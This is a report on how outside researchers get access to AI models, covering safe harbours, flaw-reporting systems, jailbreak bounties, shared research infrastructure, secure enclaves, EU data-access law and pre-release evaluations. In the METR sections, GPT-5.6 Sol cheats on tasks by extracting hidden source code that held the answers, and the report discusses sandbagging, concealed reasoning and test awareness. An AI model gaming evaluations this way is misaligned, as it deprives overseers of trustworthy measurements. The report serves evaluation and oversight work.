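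In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It defined this as testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other businesses, said the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. A study of racial bias or of copied film scenes, for example, may not concern a security flaw. The policy also guides only federal prosecutors, so it does not prevent a provider from suing, and the department can change it.

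Copyright law adds another risk, because Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Security researchers have won an exemption, and a 2023 petition requested one for research on bias in generative AI. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, mainly because it attributed the researchers' difficulties to providers' control over accounts rather than to Section 1201.

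A provider can remove only some of these risks. It can give up its own right to sue under either act or for breach of contract. Declaring the research authorised would probably also weaken a criminal case under the computer act, which depends on a lack of authorisation. But the provider cannot give anyone immunity from prosecution. In some jurisdictions, knowingly generating certain kinds of images is a crime even for a researcher, and Longpre and colleagues think reliable protection may require legislation. A provider also cannot stop a film studio from suing over images that a researcher reproduced, or authorise tests of another company's product that uses its model.

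### From safe harbour to flaw reports

Longpre and Appel explain that a flaw in one model is often present in others, yet researchers tend to tell one company or nobody. To address this, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, proposed a system for receiving and acting on flaw reports. It combines a safe harbour with a standard report form and a central office, the Disclosure Coordination Center.

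The report states which system the researcher tested and when, how to reproduce the flaw, and which policy it violates. For a harmful output, it should also state how often the output occurs. The center would pass the report on to every affected company, set a confidentiality period for sensitive flaws, and eventually inform the public. Providers would accept anonymous reports and would accept reports about safety as well as security.

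Part of the same group has since built FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws. In their paper on the tool, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three allowed anonymous reports, while nine allowed public disclosure. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more. With FLARE-AI, a researcher fills in one form and chooses which organisations receive it. When the tool launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

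Reporters using FLARE-AI also state at the start whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal to possess whatever the researcher's intentions. If it does, the tool directs them to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the material. Only one of the 12 older systems gave any guidance on such material.

### Who has adopted what

No provider has adopted the 2024 proposal in full. The table's information on OpenAI's safe harbour and on Cohere comes from Klyman and colleagues. Its information on the other AI providers and on bounties (payments for reported flaws) comes from *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). The table also includes IBM's policy (2025) and the standard text that HackerOne offers (2026).

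| Organisation | Protection or reporting channel | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safe harbour that includes some academic research on model safety; bounty for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Unclear scope of the safe harbour; bounty only for accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | A similar weapons bounty; a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, open to anyone | Confidentiality agreement for the weapons bounty; no payment for cyber reports |
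| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | At most, disclosure programmes for conventional security flaws | No jailbreaks |
| Cohere | Permission for adversarial testing if the researcher reports the harmful outputs | No explicit legal promise |
| IBM | Safe harbour policy of February 2025 | Security research only |
| HackerOne | Standard AI research safe harbour for its customers, since January 2026 | Each customer has to opt in |

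HackerOne's text is the closest to the legal safe harbour proposed in 2024. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service and support researchers if others sue them. The text covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs as well as security flaws. HackerOne also says that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw the protection afterwards, but it does not describe an appeals process for suspended accounts.

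HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but customers have to select the AI version. The launch announcement named no company that had selected it. The announcement listed Anthropic among HackerOne's customers, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the AI version.

Researchers who join the weapons bounties get permission to test but give up control over publication. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a participant may therefore be unable to warn another provider whose model has the same flaw. People who report without joining a bounty may get no substantive answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that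 worked across many kinds of harmful request, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's cyber channel has much better terms. Researchers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, they can tell other affected companies, and they can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute these terms to outside pressure, because Anthropic set up the channel after the US government reportedly made it suspend access to Fable 5 over the model's cyber capabilities. If they are right, researchers' terms depend more on who is pressing the company about a subject than on how dangerous the subject is.

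Disclose.io, a project that promotes safe-harbour language, reviewed ten state bills on advanced AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). Four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The review was about security researchers who use a model to test other systems. None of the bills gives them a safe harbour or creates a new offence for them. But a provider with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has one more reason to refuse a request that looks suspicious, and would have the same reason to suspend an account used to test the model itself.

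Connecticut defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access, so a test the system's owner has approved falls outside the definition. Providers therefore need not count such tests among the risks they must plan for, but the definition does not oblige them to allow the tests. Klyman and colleagues want lawmakers to mandate safe harbours if companies do not adopt them voluntarily, and cite the European Union's protections for research on social media platforms as a precedent.

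### Would it protect malicious users?

Criminals might also try to use the safe harbour to keep their accounts open while they attack a model's safeguards. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what a person does, regardless of who they claim to be. Anyone who breaks the law or the disclosure rules loses the protection when a court or reviewer later examines their conduct.

This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, since a provider can still sue an impostor afterwards, and the threat of a lawsuit over terms of service deters few people who want to build a weapon. It is less convincing for the technical safe harbour, because closing an account prevents further harmful outputs, while a later review cannot take back instructions the model has already given.

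Requiring researchers to register in advance deals with part of this problem. An unregistered attacker gains nothing from the safe harbour, and the provider can still suspend the account. That leaves people who steal a researcher's key and registered researchers who mean harm. The safe harbour does not switch off refusals or filters for them, but it may give them many more attempts. With enough attempts, even a safeguard that rarely fails will probably fail at least once.

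How much a provider should vet researchers therefore depends on what they are studying. One more copied film scene or biased job reference does little damage, so a provider could leave accounts open for this research and review them afterwards. For biological weapons, a single success could be disastrous, so a provider has good reason to check people first. But that doesn't mean it should also control what they publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

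Vetting also burdens honest researchers. They have to tell the company who they are and what they are looking for before they begin, which may be unacceptable to a journalist, and researchers without an institution may not qualify. Strict enforcement without exemptions discourages researchers more than criminals, who have no reason to respect the terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

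No one knows how much misuse a technical safe harbour would let through, and Longpre and colleagues themselves call for empirical work on the question. Providers are best placed to do this work because only they can check what the owners of suspended accounts were doing.

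## Shared infrastructure and model hubs

A provider that vets the people who study its models can also keep out its critics. Another body could instead choose the researchers, pay for their access, host the model, or run their experiments and pass on the results. Several organisations already do some of this, though mostly with open models or with credits donated by the provider.

### The National AI Research Resource

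The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers free use of computers, data, software and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 together with other agencies, companies and nonprofits. Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, but most resources are open to non-citizens. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe the procedure:

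1. The researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages, with a calculation of the resources needed.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds held about once a month.
3. A committee matches the selected proposals to resources. Every organisation that supplies resources has a representative on this committee.
4. Successful applicants hear within three months, and setting up their access takes another one to three weeks.
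5. They use the resources within 12 months, report on their progress and make their results public.

Peer reviewers judge NAIRR proposals, so the provider has less control than in its own credit programme, though it still has a seat on the matching committee. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to have their applications hidden from the companies. Applicants who want OpenAI credits can't, so OpenAI may learn in advance who plans to test its models and how. NAIRR requires researchers to publish their results openly, which is much better for them than the confidentiality agreements of the weapons bounties.

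The donors also set conditions. The table shows what some of them promised for the pilot, according to NSF.

| Donor | Contribution | Condition or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits | Research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Applied research and courses at historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
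| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, with access to OpenAI models such as GPT-4 | Broad, including tools for research on fairness, privacy and security |
| Anthropic | API access to Claude for 10 researchers | Projects related to climate change |
| Hugging Face | 100 computing grants | Demonstrations, evaluation, inference and fine-tuning |

OpenAI's first donation was for people who study models, while Anthropic's was for people who use them. A researcher who wanted to test Claude for bias would therefore not have qualified for Anthropic's. According to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*, Microsoft later offered up to $3.5 million in Azure credits through a separate track for close collaborations, but only for certain scientific problems, such as drug discovery. The call for projects has since closed.

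A NAIRR award can be much larger than a provider's standard grant. In a guide for applicants, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) present a request for GPT-4o tokens as an excellent example. The applicants wanted to answer questions from users of a data portal and expected to need 50 million input tokens and 75 million output tokens a month, at $5 and $15 per million. The monthly cost is

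50 × $5 + 75 × $15 = $1,375,

or $16,500 a year. (The applicants' own figures, $1,335 and $16,000, are slightly too low, in a guide that urges people to show their maths.) This is more than 16 times OpenAI's standard grant. But OpenAI's $1 million would pay for only about 60 projects of this size, and its whole donation of $1.25 million is at most 0.5% of the sum it promised to outside research in July 2026. NAIRR also expected applicants to have other funding for the research itself, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so it paid for tokens but not for the student who analyses the answers.

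The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making NAIRR permanent, as Government Executive (2026) reports. In September, NSF said NAIRR had supported over 800 research projects. These projects span many fields, and the total does not show how many studied a closed model. NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) says the center will run a national portal, train and support users, and coordinate the organizations that supply resources.

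Access to closed models still depends largely on what the companies choose to give. OpenAI and Anthropic were on the list of contributors in January 2026, but the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Nvidia were paused. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page warns that resources may disappear from the catalogue once projects use up a donation.

NAIRR could in principle offer deeper access than ordinary customers have. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, has supported a research API connected to NAIRR, with more access for more trusted researchers, according to NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). Bruch's list of the operations center's tasks does not include building such an API.

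A university can also choose which projects get access. Anthropic gave $1 million in Claude credits to the Data Sciences Institute at the University of Toronto, whose review committee awards up to $100,000 per project. The institute's *Claude API Credit Award* (2026) adds no restrictions to Anthropic's usual terms. This arrangement is close to the delegation that Longpre and colleagues wanted in 2024, but only institute members with faculty posts at Toronto or a partner institution are eligible. The larger awards are for research workflows like those in Anthropic's guide for the life sciences, so they too mainly support people who use Claude to research other subjects.

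### Hugging Face and the cloud platforms

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for others to download, but it can offer a model this way only if the developer has released the weights. For a closed model, it can host a small web application that passes a visitor's requests to the provider's API. The provider still receives and charges for every request and can close the account used to send it, so the application gives researchers no deeper access than the API does.

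Hugging Face is more useful for sharing what researchers produce. They can publish their test questions, the model's answers and the code that scored them, so that others can check a result after the provider has retired the model. As part of its NAIRR contribution, Hugging Face also promised leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on the same test. However, developers can train on a public test's questions, deliberately or by accident.

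Some cloud companies can offer closed models, which Hugging Face cannot, because they have agreements with providers to run them on their own servers. For example, NAIRR users can reach OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, which also offers more than a thousand others. A researcher can then use one account for the closed model, the open models they want to compare with it, and the computers they use to analyse the results.

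Some cloud companies also sell fine-tuning of closed models. In 2024 Amazon introduced it for Claude 3 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, although Anthropic did not offer it through its own API. The customer uploads examples of requests and desired answers, the cloud service trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer uses that version without receiving its weights. This grey-box access lets a researcher test whether a few hundred harmful examples weaken a model's refusals, if the terms of service permit it. But the model provider and the cloud company decide which models customers can fine-tune, and these are often not the most capable ones.

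Cloud companies are also not neutral intermediaries. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues' definition of independence covers influence from both the infrastructure supplier and the developer, which share a financial interest in these cases. A cloud company may also add its own filters to a model, so a refusal rate measured on Azure may not hold for the same model on OpenAI's API.

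### Experiments on a model's internals

For open models, researchers already have a shared service that offers much more than text, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). It hosts open-weight models that are too large for most university laboratories to run, and lets researchers read and change the models' activations remotely. NDIF grew out of a 2023 proposal by David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, for a national facility that would run large models for researchers. Harrington and Vermeulen mention the proposed facility as a way to audit models by sending queries to shared hardware.

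Researchers write an experiment using a programming library called NNsight, and NDIF carries it out while the model runs and returns the values they chose to save. For example, a researcher might have the model process the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in", record the activations at the twentieth layer, replace them with those from a sentence about the Colosseum, and let the model continue. If the model then answers "Rome", the replaced activations probably carried information about the location. Several researchers can share one copy of the model because none of them permanently changes its weights.

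A provider could run the same kind of interface on a closed model, but it would have to restrict what comes back. Many parts of a language model multiply an input vector x by a matrix of weights W to give an output y = Wx. Suppose x has 10,000 entries and a researcher can record x and y for every token. With 10,000 linearly independent inputs, the researcher can put the inputs side by side in a matrix X and the outputs in a matrix Y, and calculate

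W = YX⁻¹.

Unlimited access to a closed model's activations could amount to giving away its weights, because a researcher might be able to calculate the weights from the activations. A text of about 7,500 words would provide activations for about 10,000 tokens. The researcher would have to repeat the calculation for each matrix, and rounding errors would make it harder. NDIF doesn't have this problem because anyone can download the weights of its models.

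The provider could instead keep the activations on its server and return only a summary. For example, a researcher might train a simple classifier on the activations to predict whether a statement is true, and receive only the classifier's accuracy. The server could also run the method that Angell and colleagues used to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers, and return a single probability for each request.

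There are also practical difficulties. Researchers need to know something about a model's structure to specify a layer, and providers often keep that structure secret. Systems that serve paying customers handle many requests at once and are built for speed, so the provider would probably need a separate copy of the model for experiments, and someone would have to pay for it. Changing activations can also switch off a model's refusals, so a provider would want to vet researchers or keep harmful answers on the server, where an automated judge could score them. These problems look solvable for studies that need only a few summary numbers, but the restrictions would remove much of the value of exploratory work, in which researchers look through raw activations without knowing what they will find.

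### Secure enclaves

In an ordinary API test, the evaluator has to show the provider every question. This matters when the questions are sensitive, as in a test about biological weapons, or when the provider could train the next model on them. The provider does not want to hand over its weights either. A secure enclave can protect both the questions and the weights. It is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

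OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried out this approach in a 2024 pilot by Trask and colleagues. An evaluation in an enclave generally works like this:

1. The provider and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and on what it may release, such as the share of questions the model answers correctly. Both can read the program.
2. A computer loads the program into the enclave. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip. Each side checks that the fingerprint belongs to the program it approved.
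3. The provider submits the encrypted weights. The evaluator submits the encrypted questions and the correct answers. Both release their decryption keys only to the enclave.
4. Inside the enclave, the program decrypts everything, puts the questions to the model and scores its answers.
5. The enclave releases the agreed result and erases the rest.

The questions stay hidden from the provider and the weights from the evaluator. If the agreed result is one score, neither party sees the individual answers. The evaluator can also show others the signed fingerprint as evidence that the agreed program ran.

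Evaluators who cannot see the model need another way to find mistakes in their code. Under an earlier OpenMined proposal, which Harrington and Vermeulen summarise, auditors practise on a mock model and mock data, then submit their code. The developer runs it on the real system, and the auditors download the results. This is simpler than an enclave, but the developer can read the code and any questions in it. Combining the two would let an evaluator test the code on the mock model and then run it privately on the real one.

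Secure enclaves are still awkward to use. Charnock and colleagues, citing the 2024 pilot, note that all parties have to be online at the same time. They also expect that privacy-preserving tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. A frontier model runs on many processors, which all have to be inside the protected area, and encrypting the traffic between them takes time. If the program fails halfway through, both sides may have to approve a corrected version and start again, which is a serious problem for an evaluator who has only a week.

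An enclave also cannot verify that the provider submitted the right model. A provider could submit a safer version than the one it sells, and the program would still run as agreed. The enclave could record a fingerprint of the weights, but someone would still have to check that the public product uses the same weights. Harrington and Vermeulen have a similar worry about research APIs, and recommend that people who want to evaluate a deployed model test it through the ordinary commercial interface. Enclaves are therefore best suited to a fixed, confidential test of a model whose identity someone can verify. They are poorly suited to investigating a surprising result, because the enclave erases the answers the evaluator would need to read.

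### The proposal for an independent mediator

Someone still has to decide who may use the technology. Harrington and Vermeulen propose an independent body that would select and vet researchers, distribute subsidised API access, and authorise deeper access to models, data and internal documents. It would cover models before and after release. They suggest that an existing organisation, such as NAIRR or a government AI safety institute, could do this voluntarily, or that the industry could fund a new one. They also want some researchers to have continuing access, because monitoring a product over several years does not fit into a single project proposal.

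In 2022, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed a milder version, a review board for foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes). Researchers would tell the board what they wanted to study and what access they needed, and the board would recommend proposals to the developer. The board could make a refusal more embarrassing, but the developer would keep the final decision.

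Harrington and Vermeulen doubt that voluntary cooperation will be enough, since some companies had been reluctant to give even the UK's AI Safety Institute access before release. They suggest that legislation based on Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act may have to require access. The act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

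Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Paragraph 12 covers data that is already publicly accessible on a platform, and the platforms check who qualifies. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, and the Weizenbaum Institute gives personalised recommendation histories and internal documentation as examples. Researchers apply for non-public data to a Digital Services Coordinator, the independent authority in each member state that decides whether to approve them. Much of the work falls to Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the large platforms have their European base there.

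The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children, or assess what the company does about them. Once a coordinator has approved a request, the company can object only if it does not have the data, or if access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information. A provider could try to use the second objection often, since it treats much about its models as confidential. But it has to give a reason that the law recognises, whereas Anthropic can reject an application for free credits without explanation.

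### What Article 40 has delivered

The coordinators began assessing the first applications for vetted access on 29 October 2025. By 19 May 2026 they had received 49 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission reported no completed data access. Most of the applications concerned social media, though some dealt with AI features.

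One early applicant was AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems. It asked Google for data about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. The group argues in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that these summaries could take away visitors that news sites depend on. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that AlgorithmWatch is already using its access to investigate the summaries. But AlgorithmWatch had announced only a request, so it is unclear whether Google has handed over any data.

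Under the public-data route, the Commission has opened several proceedings, accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, and fined X. The Weizenbaum Institute reports that in the first year researchers faced inconsistent forms, delays by platforms and poor data. A legal right evidently does not make companies cooperate quickly, but it lets the Commission punish those that don't, which no credit programme or voluntary safe harbour allows.

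Article 40 now covers at least part of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search, and it is unsettled whether the designation extends to this chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", and think there is a case for including the chat function among them. If regulators accept this, vetted researchers could request data on, for instance, how ChatGPT affects users' mental health. If they don't, the requests most clearly covered will be about how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources.

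Under either reading, outsiders could obtain usage data that OpenAI has not published. This would be less useful for studying the model itself. Article 40 provides access to data, and researchers probably could not use it to make OpenAI run an experiment on a model's activations or supply a helpful-only version. The designation of ChatGPT also gives researchers no rights over Claude, or over a model that OpenAI has not yet released.

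## Testing by contracted evaluators before release

Discovering a model's dangerous abilities is most useful before the model goes on sale, when the provider can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the launch. Article 40 gives researchers no access at that stage, and the credit programmes exclude unreleased models. Apart from government institutes, most outsiders who test a model before release are evaluators who were invited by the provider and signed a contract with it.

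### How a provider arranges an evaluation

The provider invites an evaluator, who signs a non-disclosure agreement. The evaluator gets temporary access to one or more checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model still in development. The evaluator runs tests and drafts a report, the provider reviews the draft, and the evaluator publishes the approved text. The provider often summarizes the report in its system card, a document about the model's tests and safeguards that it publishes at launch.

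OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes external testing from the provider's side. OpenAI invites some teams to apply their own methods to a risk such as cyberattacks or deception, and asks others to review its own experiments. It also has specialists try the model on tasks from their field and answer a survey. For GPT-5, for example, biologists worked through their own scenarios with a helpful-only version and scored how much it would help an expert compared with a novice.

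OpenAI chose to have outsiders review its own experiments on gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights. The company had fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and thought few outsiders had the equipment to do the same. Over several weeks, the reviewers studied the results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting others. A review like this can find mistakes and costs much less than repeating the experiments, but it covers only the experiments the company decided to run.

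By default, evaluators get the version that OpenAI intends to release. If an evaluation requires more, the company may provide a helpful-only model or confidential information. Teams that tested GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks had versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's chain of thought to check whether it was deliberately underperforming. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to retain the evaluators' data.

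OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of the model, though some decline the money. It never makes payment depend on the results.

OpenAI's published contract excerpts give it extensive control over what evaluators can say. Evaluators may use their work for non-commercial research, but they need written approval before publishing or disclosing it. Confidential information includes the unreleased model, its outputs, and anything the evaluator created or discovered by using it. Once OpenAI releases a model, results from the public version are no longer confidential under this definition, but results from a helpful-only version or an early checkpoint remain confidential because those versions are never released to the public. Another excerpt lifts most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. The contract terms are also confidential, so an evaluator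 may need permission even to explain the restrictions.

### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, published a log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR gets access to an early checkpoint |
| 5 November | OpenAI adds a version with visible reasoning; METR sends OpenAI a list of questions |
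| 7 November | METR gets another checkpoint |
| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most important questions |
| 11 November | OpenAI says that the checkpoint of 7 November is the final one |
| 12 November | OpenAI says that a bug may have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests |
| 14 November | METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report for review |

The report uses only results that METR collected after the warning about the bug, except where it refers to an early checkpoint. METR therefore had about two days to collect new results before it sent the preliminary version. The earlier work was still useful because METR had read failed runs by an early checkpoint and found seven tasks that were broken or unclear.

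The list of questions covered facts that METR could not test itself. OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, that training had not directly pressured the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. It also said it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. If one were false, METR could have underestimated the model without noticing anything wrong in its data.

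METR read or scanned the model's reasoning in only 81 runs, and could not finish a like-for-like comparison between its own agent software and OpenAI's. It did not assess the model's alignment, or whether the model might sabotage work inside OpenAI. METR thought a convincing assessment of sabotage might need much closer collaboration with the developer.

The evaluation also shows why free tokens matter to an evaluator who refuses payment, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the group does. METR checked 385 runs on its longer tasks for cheating, and allowed up to 32 million tokens per run. If every run had used its full budget, at the median input price of $2 per million tokens given earlier, the bill would have been

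385 × 32 × $2 ≈ $25,000,

or 25 times a standard credit grant, for one model.

### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR, OpenAI supplied:

- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, without the usual safeguards, through the API
- the model's raw chain of thought
- a guide for setting up the model in OpenAI's own coding software
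- updated answers to a questionnaire on the main claims about risk, which METR had written for an earlier project

This was generous access by the standards of the field, yet METR did not get a robust measurement. It was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. METR has the model attempt many tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, which can take the form

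P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. If a model solves nearly all the short tasks, they reveal little about where the curve crosses one half, so the estimate depends on a small number of long ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of these tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

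| Cheating attempts counted as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the same choice had changed the estimate only from about 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving the attempts out did not help, because METR then had no data for several of the long tasks it needed most. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

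The weakness was in the tasks, so more access to the model would not have solved this problem. METR would have needed long tasks on which the model could not cheat, and these take time to write and test. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. These conclusions may well be right, but they rest partly on evidence from the company under evaluation.

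OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and trade secrets, and says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. METR could also freely publish anything based only on information that was public by then. But OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

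The known redactions from such reviews seem modest. After the GPT-5 evaluation in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed three: details of the assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none affected the conclusions. But if a provider blocked an evaluator's main conclusion and the report never appeared, the confidentiality agreement might also prevent the evaluator from saying so, and it would look to outsiders as if no evaluation had taken place.

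### How much time evaluators get

Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not unusual. The table draws on a list in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with Claude and spot-checked. The times listed may not be typical, because companies disclosed none for many other models. SecureBio tests models for biological risks.

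| Model | Evaluator | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | Access seven days before launch |
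| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

All these periods are shorter than the EU code's 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues say that even three weeks is usually too little time for evaluators to build the software a new model needs to act as an agent. A model may then score poorly only because evaluators lacked the time to bring out its full abilities.

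Time is especially short when an evaluator needs to check whether a reassuring result is reliable. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but was concerned that the model might have recognised the tests. To check, an evaluator might have to design scenarios that look less like tests and rerun the evaluation, which is hard to do in a week.

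Apollo did not give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. The deadline suited Anthropic's launch but left the company and the public without Apollo's judgment, though the lack of an assessment is not evidence of whether the model was safe.

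Longer periods have drawbacks too. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company needs staff to supervise the evaluators, may have to delay the launch, and may change the model so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the released version. The log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that the last problem is real, but evaluators can use an early checkpoint to prepare and debug their tests, then repeat the important ones on the final version. This still requires a few days at the end when the model doesn't change, which METR did not get.

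### The pilot Frontier Risk Report

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worried that later models might only be learning to hide misbehaviour better. It said a traditional evaluation before release could not rule this out, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. A company can also use a model internally for months before launching it, or never launch it.

METR had already tried a different procedure with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses risks from the AI agents that these companies use inside their own organisations. METR examined each company as a whole, over a fixed period from 16 February to 16 March, so no launch date determined when the work had to end. The procedure was as follows:

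1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also supplied confidential information about what they could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. It could have details removed or made anonymous.
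4. METR wrote a public report on all four companies and sent them a draft a week before publication. It made minor corrections and added some information in response to their comments.
5. METR published the report. The companies had no right to approve it as a whole.

Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without METR naming it, which METR calls a silent exit. This option probably made it easier to recruit companies to an untested procedure, since joining did not commit them to a public result. But readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. A company that expected an embarrassing report would have had the most reason to leave, so the four that remained may make the industry look better than it is.

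METR was unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. That need was one reason it offered the silent exit, and METR objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly serious. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, so readers would have learned little about which of the four was most careful.

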